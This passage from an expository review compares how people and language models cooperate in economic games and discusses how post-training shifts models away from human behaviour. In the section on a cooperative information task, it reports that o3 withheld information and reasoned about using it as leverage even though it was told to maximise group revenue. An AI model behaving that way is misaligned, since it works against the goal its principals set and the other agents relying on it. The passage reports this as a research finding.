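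The importance of repeated dealings doesn't excuse people who fail to cooperate in a repeated game. They played the same partner repeatedly and could earn more by cooperating, yet many still defected after 14 games of practice. Fear of exploitation explains this, but the fear cost both partners money if each would have cooperated with someone they trusted.

Revenge on generous people is harder to judge. Where police and courts are weak, a readiness to hit back at anyone might keep a person safe. But the sixteen cities experiment did not measure whether it does, and one could excuse almost any laboratory mistake by supposing that it helps people somewhere else. In this game, the habit went together with low contributions and harmed the groups of those who took revenge.

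### Which people?

An agent meant to match people has to match a particular group of people. The average contribution with punishment across all 16 cities is 12.9 tokens. An agent that gave this amount would closely match people in Minsk, but it would give 5 tokens too few for Boston and 7 too many for Athens. To match people in a setting without punishment, it would have to give less in Boston than it would with punishment, and slightly more in Athens.

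An average can also misdescribe the people in a single experiment. When Fehr and Gächter's strangers could punish each other, their final contributions averaged 12.3 tokens but covered the whole range. The most common choice was 15, and only 14% of players made it. It is also hard to sort people into fixed types. If a free-rider is someone who contributes nothing in most rounds without punishment, 53% of players among strangers were free-riders, compared with 20% of those with fixed partners. Both groups were Zurich students, so many people who free-ride among strangers would presumably contribute if they kept the same partners.

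Conditional cooperators also differ from one another. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) studied groups in which some members got a higher return from the project than others. About 17% of conditional cooperators gave more when their own return was high and less when it was low. Another 27% reacted in only one of these cases, and 25% moved their contributions in the same direction in both. A model that treats conditional cooperators as a single type would not capture these differences.

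Researchers don't always agree on which strategies people use, even in the same game. Dal Bó and Fréchette list two experiments with the same payoffs and a 50% chance of another round. In the first, an estimate based on people's choices put the share who always defect at 91%. In the second, where participants stated their strategies, the share was 53%. Part of the difficulty is that two people who cooperate throughout never reveal how either would have responded to a defection. An agent trained on their choices could copy every one and still respond to a partner's first defection in a way that neither person would have.

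A developer could instead build a population of agents with the same mixture of strategies as some human population, or match each agent to the person it represents. The first approach would deliberately give some users an agent that always defects. The second would give a wary person a wary agent, even if they are wary only because of bad luck with earlier partners. Either way, someone must still decide whether to match how people play in their first game or their fifteenth. In the repeated game with a 10.5% chance of continuing, agents would cooperate about half the time under the first choice and a fifth of the time under the second. Someone who picks Boston over Athens because its students contributed more is using the group optimum as the standard.

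## How language models cooperate compared with people

People miss out on gains in most of the games described so far, so a language model that plays differently could do better than people do, or worse. Early studies mostly compared models with people rather than with the best possible result, and many found that the models were nicer.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen comparisons from 2022 onwards. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker reported that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In the 100-round games covered by *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than a typical person, and Llama 3 less so. Akata and colleagues published their study in 2025 but tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, which did well in games that reward self-interest. The models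 did worse than people in games that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different event.

Teo suggests that models retrieve the classical solutions to famous games from their training data, while people can't fully compute those solutions and so deviate from them. One study in the review fits this idea: models with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game than to people's play. The prisoner's dilemma figures don't fit it, because the classical solution is to defect and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did.

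### Cooperating with whom?

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people in a 2022 experiment. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others got new ones. For the second condition, the researchers told the model that its partners would change.

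| Player | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated half as often when their partners changed, which makes sense because a stranger can't return the favour later. No model showed a drop of similar size. Gemma's drop was the largest, and two of the five models cooperated more with changing partners.

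Qwen earned 300 points in the changing-partner condition, while people averaged 157, but Qwen's partner was a model that also cooperated every time. Among people who cooperate 28.5% of the time, a player who always cooperates can expect about 86 points and one who always defects about 186. Playing with them, Qwen would have earned little more than half the human average, though its partners would have done well. The evidence is thin, because Gao and Raffo used no significance tests and most of the models they tested date from 2023 or 2024.

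More recent models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People's rate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is near the middle of that range. The table shows three of the models. The human figures come from separate reviews and experiments.

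| Player | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |
| People | about 37% (one-shot) | – | – | 10–20% |

These models depart from human play in different directions. GPT-5 Nano played close to the equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly kept cooperating to the end. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma lowers the player's own payoff by less than it raises the partner's, so it is better than human play judged by the group optimum but worse by the player's own payoff.

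Overall cooperation rates depend heavily on the partners. Affonso's cheaper models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The nine strongest played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. If Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the response rates in the table and its partners cooperated 28.5% of the time, it would cooperate only about 30% of the time. That is close to the rate for people in the 2022 experiment, even though the model's overall rate is almost double the human average.

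A developer's next model can also behave very differently from its last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training. A company that replaces its negotiating agent with a newer version would need to test cooperation again.

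### A realistic crowd of unrealistic players

A group of models can resemble a group of people even when the individual models do not behave like individual people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed models in the two networks used in an earlier experiment with people. In one network, 625 players each played a prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours on a grid. In the other, 604 players each had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

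The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Part of the match at group level therefore comes from this selection. As in the human groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

The individual players were much less realistic. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. For Llama 4, the average was 29% and the standard deviation only 7 points. In two of the four conditions, simulated players who chose at random, all with the same probability of cooperating (the human average), matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

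Llama 4's cooperation also usually depended more steeply on its neighbours' cooperation than people's did. On the grid, after it had defected, it even responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones made some of the group measures more realistic but didn't correct how Llama 4 responded to its neighbours. A city that used such a simulation to find out whether a few generous residents would win over their neighbours could easily get the wrong answer.

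Llama 4 also did not improve on people by behaving differently from them. Mutual cooperation gives a pair the highest total payoff in this game, and the models cooperated less than people on the grid.

### Shared apples and free information

People also did better than models at protecting a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard with six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. A greedy bot picked apples throughout. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game.

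The researchers scored each group on how many apples and trees remained, how equally players shared the apples, and how long they waited between apples. Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups, and their scores stayed fairly steady as the disruptions got worse. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents considerably, but they still scored lower than the human groups, which did nearly as well without communication as with it.

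In a harsher version, which lasted four times as long and had slower regrowth, people still had about 60% of the trees left at the end. The researchers didn't try this version with GPT-4, whose groups had already stripped the orchard in the shorter games. They suspect that people spared the last apple on a tree and the agents did not. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and it played from written descriptions of the screen, so it may have failed partly because it misunderstood where the apples were.

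*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the temptation to take too much that players face in the orchard. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Asking for information carried no penalty, and neither did sending it, since the sender kept it too. The instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

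The researchers tested eight models from 2025. They automated the requests in one condition and the sharing in another to find out why groups fell short. The table gives six models' results as a proportion of the simple program's.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
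| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and finishing its tasks. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did almost as well as the program when sharing was automatic, but very badly when it had to decide whether to share. About 39% of o3's written thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent almost tripled o3's output.

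The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. In normal play the model answered about 95% of requests, but its output fell by two-thirds when the system automatically made requests on its behalf. Unwillingness to share can't be the whole explanation, and the large number of automatic requests may have caused problems too. No human groups did this task, so the experiment shows that the models fell short of what was possible but doesn't show whether people would have done better.

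### Paying to avert a disaster

In all these games, more cooperation is better for the group. In the climate game from the previous section, however, the best amount to contribute depends on the risk of catastrophe. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on this game. As before, six players with 40 units each pay up to 4 units a round into a pool for ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys what the players have left with probability $p$.

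If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. These are equal when

$$40(1-p) = 20, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Below a risk of one half, the group does best when nobody contributes. Above it, the group does best by reaching exactly 120.

The models were ones a company might plausibly use to run many agents at once. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%. The last two columns cover all eleven levels.

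| Model | Contribution at 0% risk | Average contribution at 10% and 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost compared with the group optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 80% |

At risks above zero, average contributions differed by at most 0.2 units between low and high risks for every model except Grok. Grok contributed somewhat more as the risk rose, but this increase disappeared when the researchers reran the game or reworded the prompt.

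Gemini and Grok groups reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's only 5, because Grok's players went on contributing after the target was met. Qwen's players usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Its groups contributed almost enough to reach the target but missed it. Every group would have reached it if each player had contributed the same amount in the last round as in the ninth.

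### When nothing is at risk

At zero risk there is no catastrophe to prevent, and the pool returns nothing. A player who contributes 20 units ends up with 20 instead of 40, and no other player gains. Contributing nothing is therefore best for both the player and the group, whatever the others do, which makes it both the equilibrium and the group optimum. Four of the five models contributed anyway, which resembles cooperation but left the group worse off.

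One could blame the instructions. The original prompt called the pool a climate account and said that the group "must" reach the target, without stating what the player was trying to achieve. A model could reasonably infer that the task was to fill the pool. Huynh and colleagues therefore replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, but the same four models still contributed between 18 and 40 units at zero risk. The researchers then kept the neutral wording and added that the player cared only about its own final payoff. These were the average contributions:

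| Model, with a selfish goal stated | 0% risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

For Claude and Gemini, the missing goal seems to explain most of the waste at zero risk. But they still paid a full share at 10% risk, where players who all keep their money can expect 36 units each instead of 20. Someone who dreads losing everything might make that choice. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk. The researchers tested only one wording of one goal, so we don't know whether a goal of maximising the group's payoff would have worked as well.

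For at least some models, ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the pattern either. When asked separately during the original version of the game, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. An evaluator who only asked these models about the game would have overestimated how well they play it.

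### Partners who make paying pointless

Huynh and colleagues also placed one copy of each model with five scripted players. If the five never contribute, the model can't reach 120 alone. If they always contribute 4, they reach 120 by the sixth round without the model's help. In both cases, the model does best by contributing nothing.

No model managed this consistently. That is partly excusable, because the models weren't told that their partners were following a script and might have contributed early to see what the others would do. Contributions made after the target is out of reach are harder to excuse. For example, if the partners have given nothing for six rounds and the model has given 2 each time, the pool would end at 108, short of the target, even if all six players gave the maximum from then on. Qwen and Grok gave an average of 12.1 and 11.1 units, respectively, after the target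 was out of reach, while the other three models gave almost nothing. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic errors may account for some of the contributions to a pool that was already full.

Most of the models responded to their partners, but rarely in the most profitable way. In the 1,000 games with scripted partners, the model played exactly optimally in 186, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share it tended to pay anyway.

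Groups that play the group optimum exactly can also fail when one member is a different model. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target by paying 20 units each. When a Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. It usually failed because nobody covered the last payment, which Qwen didn't make. Groups of Claude, which contributed slightly more than necessary, did better with a Qwen among them. Paying slightly too much can therefore help when partners are unreliable, though this can't justify paying when the risk is zero.

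### Too many cooperators

Asking a model to be cooperative can also make the group worse off. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for several games and turn them into code. They prompted the models for selfish strategies in some cases and altruistic or prosocial ones in others.

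In one game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the group cooperates, and each player who doesn't cooperate gets 1 extra point. A group of four earns 10 points in total if two cooperate but only 8 if all four do. The models' prosocial strategies cooperated in 70% to 91% of the situations that the researchers tested, which is too often to earn the group the most points. Groups did best when about half of their members had prosocial strategies and the rest had selfish ones.

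Such a balance may not last. The researchers simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude earned others more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over, and total payoffs in this game fell to 23% on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of four, they reached 57%. Results varied with how strongly users responded to payoff differences, but larger groups generally did worse.

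In the climate game, a model's distance from human behaviour is a poor guide to whether it does better than people. At 90% risk, human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time. Gemini's groups always reached it and Qwen's almost never did, so both differed from people by about 50 percentage points. But Gemini's players kept 20 units each, while Qwen's could expect to keep about 2. At 10% risk, no human group reached the target. Gemini's groups still did every time, which cost each player 16 units compared with a group in which nobody paid. A developer therefore has to measure the group's payoff to establish whether a model does better than people.

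## Whether a helpful assistant can also behave like a person

Most language models compared with people so far were finished assistants. Each started as a base model, trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, or a reasoning model that works through problems step by step. Researchers can compare a model before and after post-training to find out whether becoming helpful makes it behave less like a person.

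### Before and after post-training

Binz and colleagues made this comparison with Psych-201, their collection of experiment transcripts. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one, a participant decides whether strings of letters are English words, and rightly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model predicts each response from the transcript so far, and to score well it has to give some probability to that mistake.

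The team tested models of various sizes from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better than the post-trained model made from it. The team measured the gap as an effect size (Cohen's d), the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

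These effects are small, as psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from the base model would beat a random score from the instruction-tuned model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if post-training made no difference. But the gap appears with striking consistency.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models in predicting people may also be growing. In the Qwen family, the effect size for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the assistants got worse. The trend also covers only four generations of one model family.

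Post-training sometimes changes which answer a model ranks first, so overconfidence alone can't explain why assistants predict people less well. Overconfidence raises a model's loss but doesn't change its accuracy, which is the share of cases in which its top-ranked answer is the one the person gave. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 1.23, but both rank A first and so are equally accurate. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell after post-training in experiments with a fixed set of options. Their check doesn't show how much of the increase in loss comes from changed rankings and how much from overconfidence.

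### Games with a history

An average over hundreds of experiments can hide larger effects in some of them. Shapira and colleagues looked at games in which players react to each other. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 human decisions from four families of games:

- In bargaining, two players take turns to propose how to split a sum that loses value with each round.
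- In persuasion, a seller describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whatever the quality.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- In the matrix games, people play 10 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the battle of the sexes.

For each pair of models, the researchers checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices. They also ran the comparison on one-shot games and on choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

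| Decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
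| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The totals vary because the researchers dropped pairs in which a model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. Across the four families of repeated games, base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. The result held in both prompt formats, with base models winning about five times as often when both models received plain text and by a similar ratio when both received the chat format designed for the assistant.

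Post-trained models did better where there was no history to react to. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because one-shot games are common in textbooks and because people's choices in them are fairly close to equilibrium play (a correlation of 0.62). The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to equilibrium than the base models', with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. The first-round results fit this account, but the leads in persuasion and negotiation are small enough to be due to chance.

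The count of wins doesn't show the size of the differences, which varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's typical lead in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation. It was smallest, at 0.11, in the repeated matrix games, which include the prisoner's dilemma. The 235 comparisons also aren't independent, because many of the models are closely related and all are compared with the same human decisions. The people in these games were playing against language models but hadn't been told so for certain.

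These results measure how well the model predicts people's choices, not how it would play. At every step, the researchers gave the model the history that a real person had produced and recorded its probabilities for that person's next choice. They never let it continue from its own choices. A base model that predicts each human move well could still drift from human behaviour when it plays a whole game, as imitators can after a few small errors. Conversely, an assistant could predict that a person will retaliate without retaliating itself.

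### How rewards change the odds

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of. Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human ratings and a penalty for straying from the base model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $b$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

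$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $r(y) - b\ln\left(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\right)$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

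$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{b}\right).$$

Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/b)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a base model has learned that people cooperate 60% of the time, and raters reward cooperation 1 point more than defection. If $b$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the model cooperates about 92% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to the ten invented players from the first section, who cooperated 80% of the time after a partner cooperated and 20% after a partner defected.

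| | Base model | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation overall | 60% | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| After partner cooperated | 80% | 92% | 97% | over 99% |
| After partner defected | 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |

With the weakest penalty, the partner's last move hardly matters. A model trained this way would be a generous partner but would badly underestimate how often people retaliate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $b$ can be even more damaging in practice. If the model can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, training may concentrate it on a few acceptable responses and discard the rest of the base model's variety.

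The formula can also explain why accuracy fell in Binz and colleagues' test. If 40% of people cooperate, a base model that matches this rate predicts defection as the more likely choice and is right 60% of the time. With $b = 0.5$, the same reward raises the model's probability of cooperation to 83%, so it predicts cooperation instead and is right 40% of the time.

It is less clear that the formula explains the large differences in the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues measured correlation, which mostly ignores a general shift towards cooperation. In the table, cooperation stays more likely after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected, so with only these two histories the correlation with people's choices wouldn't change. Over many histories, the rewards would probably have to depend on the history to lower the correlation much, for example by strongly favouring forgiveness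 after a betrayal in particular. Raters may well have such preferences, but the study didn't measure them. Post-training also usually includes practice on example answers, which the formula doesn't cover.

If training mainly concentrates probability on approved answers, it should do the least harm to a model's match with people where people agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a benchmark that combines 20 sets of survey answers, judgements and choices. A model scores 100 if it reproduces the distribution of people's answers exactly, and 0 if it does no better than spreading its answers evenly over the options. Across 13 pairs of models from 2025 and earlier, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people's answers were close to evenly spread.

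### Training on human choices

Post-training can teach a model to predict people's choices instead of rewarding it for approved answers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur this way from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. They left the original model unchanged and trained added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size, on the human responses only.

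The table converts the average losses into the typical probability that each model gave to a person's actual response.

| Test | Base Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 56% | 64% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 53% | 60% |
| A choice among three options, after training on two or on more than three | 54% | 66% |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 15% | 19% |

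The effect size of 0.20 in the first row helps show how small the losses from ordinary post-training are. If responses varied equally in both studies, an effect of 0.11 would lower the typical probability from 56% to about 52%. Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on and found an average improvement of 0.28 over the base model, so the drift away from people is not inevitable.

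Centaur can also behave like people in some tasks. When it chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, with its own earlier choices as input, it earned an average of 54.1 points, while people earned 52.8. It also had the human weakness of predicting artificial agents poorly. In a test based on economic games, it correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time, and the human participants showed a similar pattern. An agent with this weakness might interact well with people but poorly with other AI agents.

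The evidence is less favourable outside psychology laboratories. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, better than its base model but only about half the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Hu and colleagues suggest that Centaur keeps the base model's variety, while instruction tuning makes a model better at doing what the question asks.

Centaur doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good imitation of a person. It did as well as its base model on standard tests of ability, but neither model is an assistant. A developer may not need one model to do both. Centaur adds very few parameters to its base model, so a company could keep a single base model with two sets of added parameters, one for helping people and one for predicting them. An assistant in a negotiation could then use the predictor to anticipate the other side without behaving like the predictor itself.

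### Giving a model someone's preferences

Training on human choices requires a lot of data, so researchers often try to change a model's behaviour through the prompt. Saponara and colleagues did this for the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let a shared pot grow. They gave each of eight language models the six choices about splitting money that a human participant had made before the game. One version of the prompt told the model that these were its own choices and that it must act accordingly. They repeated this for all 56 patterns of choices in the human sample, then averaged each model's play, giving more weight to common patterns.

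The models' errors fell by an average of 25% in the zero-end game, where players who never stop get nothing, and by 36% in the fair-end game, where they share the pot equally. These are the average errors before and after:

| Player | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Language models by default | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Language models given human preferences | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Even with human preferences, only two of the eight models came closer to people in the zero-end game than a player who flips a coin at every step, while five did in the fair-end game. The best models reached an error of about 0.1 in each game, so the method can work well. But GPT-5.4 Mini, which came closest to people in the fair-end game, had less than a 23% chance of success on the experiment's comprehension test, so a close match to human choices is weak evidence that a model understood the game.

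The models responded sensibly to the preferences in their profiles. The more weight a profile put on the other player's gains, the less likely a model generally was to stop the game, except at the last step of the zero-end game, where a considerate player should stop because passing leaves both players with nothing. This doesn't mean the models have stable preferences of their own, because when the researchers asked them to split money without a profile, some answers changed with the order of the options.

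These improvements seem to conflict with another result from Binz and colleagues. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The interviews barely helped models predict what the participant would do, with effect sizes ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. The benefit was no clearer in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

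Both results can be true because one is about groups and the other is about individuals. Saponara and colleagues compared the models' average play with people's average play. Shuffling the 56 profiles among the participants, so that generous people got selfish profiles and vice versa, would not change the models' averages. The method can therefore bring the mixture of behaviour closer to that of a human population without predicting what any particular person would do.

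The type of information may also matter. Six choices about sharing money predict how someone will play a sharing game better than their nationality does. The models in the interview test had also already read the participant's earlier responses from the same session, which probably gave them most of the information the interview could. To separate these explanations, one could give a model each centipede player's own profile, then a random player's profile, and check which better predicts that player's moves.

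Descriptions of people can even make group predictions worse. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading models of early 2025 to predict the answers of a specific group, such as people of a certain age, average scores were 1 to 5 points lower than for the general population. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

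A prompt can also describe the situation instead of the person. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, do this in two stages. The first explains the experiment's design so that the model doesn't have to infer it. The second guides the model's reasoning about what to do. They tested both stages with four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three earlier experiments. The first stage was enough for estimating how demand depends on price, but a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, in which people draw conclusions from what others do, needed both.

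A model can reason well about a situation it has misunderstood, which helps to explain why general advice such as "think step by step" has mixed results. But the second stage, guiding the model towards human reasoning, requires the researcher to know something about how people reason in that task. In a new situation nobody may know this, and a prompt that supplies the expected reasoning might just reproduce the researcher's theory.

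### Lost understanding or corrected faults?

One could see the drift away from human behaviour as a loss of understanding. An assistant has to understand people's mistakes to work out what they want, because a choice made in confusion is poor evidence of their goals. It also has to know how others will react. If a user asks whether to open with an insultingly low offer, an assistant that expects everyone to be patient and forgiving will give bad advice.

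The drift could also be an improvement. Users don't want an assistant that rejects "seaplane" as a word or falls for a trick question because many people do. On this reading, post-training worsens a model's score on Psych-201 because it removes human faults that would make an assistant less useful.

The gap was largest on tasks in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, but this doesn't settle the matter. In reasoning tasks, many of the lost human answers are probably errors that users don't want. It is harder to see what users gain when a model gets worse at predicting which words people associate with each other. Retaliation in repeated games could be good or bad, because it can start a feud but also protects people from exploitation.

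There is some evidence that models lose understanding of people in post-training. When Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, base models still beat post-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons. If post-trained models had kept all their knowledge of people and merely stopped acting on it, this instruction should have helped them more. Shapira and colleagues argue that the knowledge survives, because general damage would have made the models worse at one-shot games and lotteries too. That is a good argument against general damage, but the models could still have lost specific knowledge, such as when people take revenge, that they don't need to predict lottery choices well.

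Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger post-trained models predicted people's answers better than their base versions did. On their benchmark, SimBench, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3. They read a base model's prediction from its probabilities for each answer, but asked post-trained models to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option. They also found that post-trained models predict people much better through written percentages than through answer probabilities. Binz and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues used only the probabilities, so they may have missed knowledge that the assistants could have put into words. However, SimBench consists of single questions with no history, and post-trained models also did well on such questions in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

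A first step would be to repeat the tests on multi-round games and ask the assistants for written percentages. If they then predicted retaliation as well as base models do, the drift would be mostly a change in how they answer. Showing that the change is an improvement would take a further experiment, in which people play repeated games with a base model and its post-trained version. Researchers would need to record how well each model forecasts its partner's moves, how much both players earn, and which model's conduct people endorse afterwards. If the assistant forecast people as well as the base model did and left both players better off, post-training would have removed only faults. If its forecasts were worse, higher earnings with friendly partners would be less reassuring, because the assistant might fail to predict betrayal by a less friendly one.

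## What happens when people deal with partners that behave differently

Experiments that pair people with machines can show whether people do better with a partner that behaves as they do. An agent's behaviour can affect its own payoff, its human partner's payoff and how people treat each other afterwards, and it can improve one of these while worsening another. Games of pure coordination are the simplest case, because the person and the agent share a single score.

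### Two cooks in one kitchen

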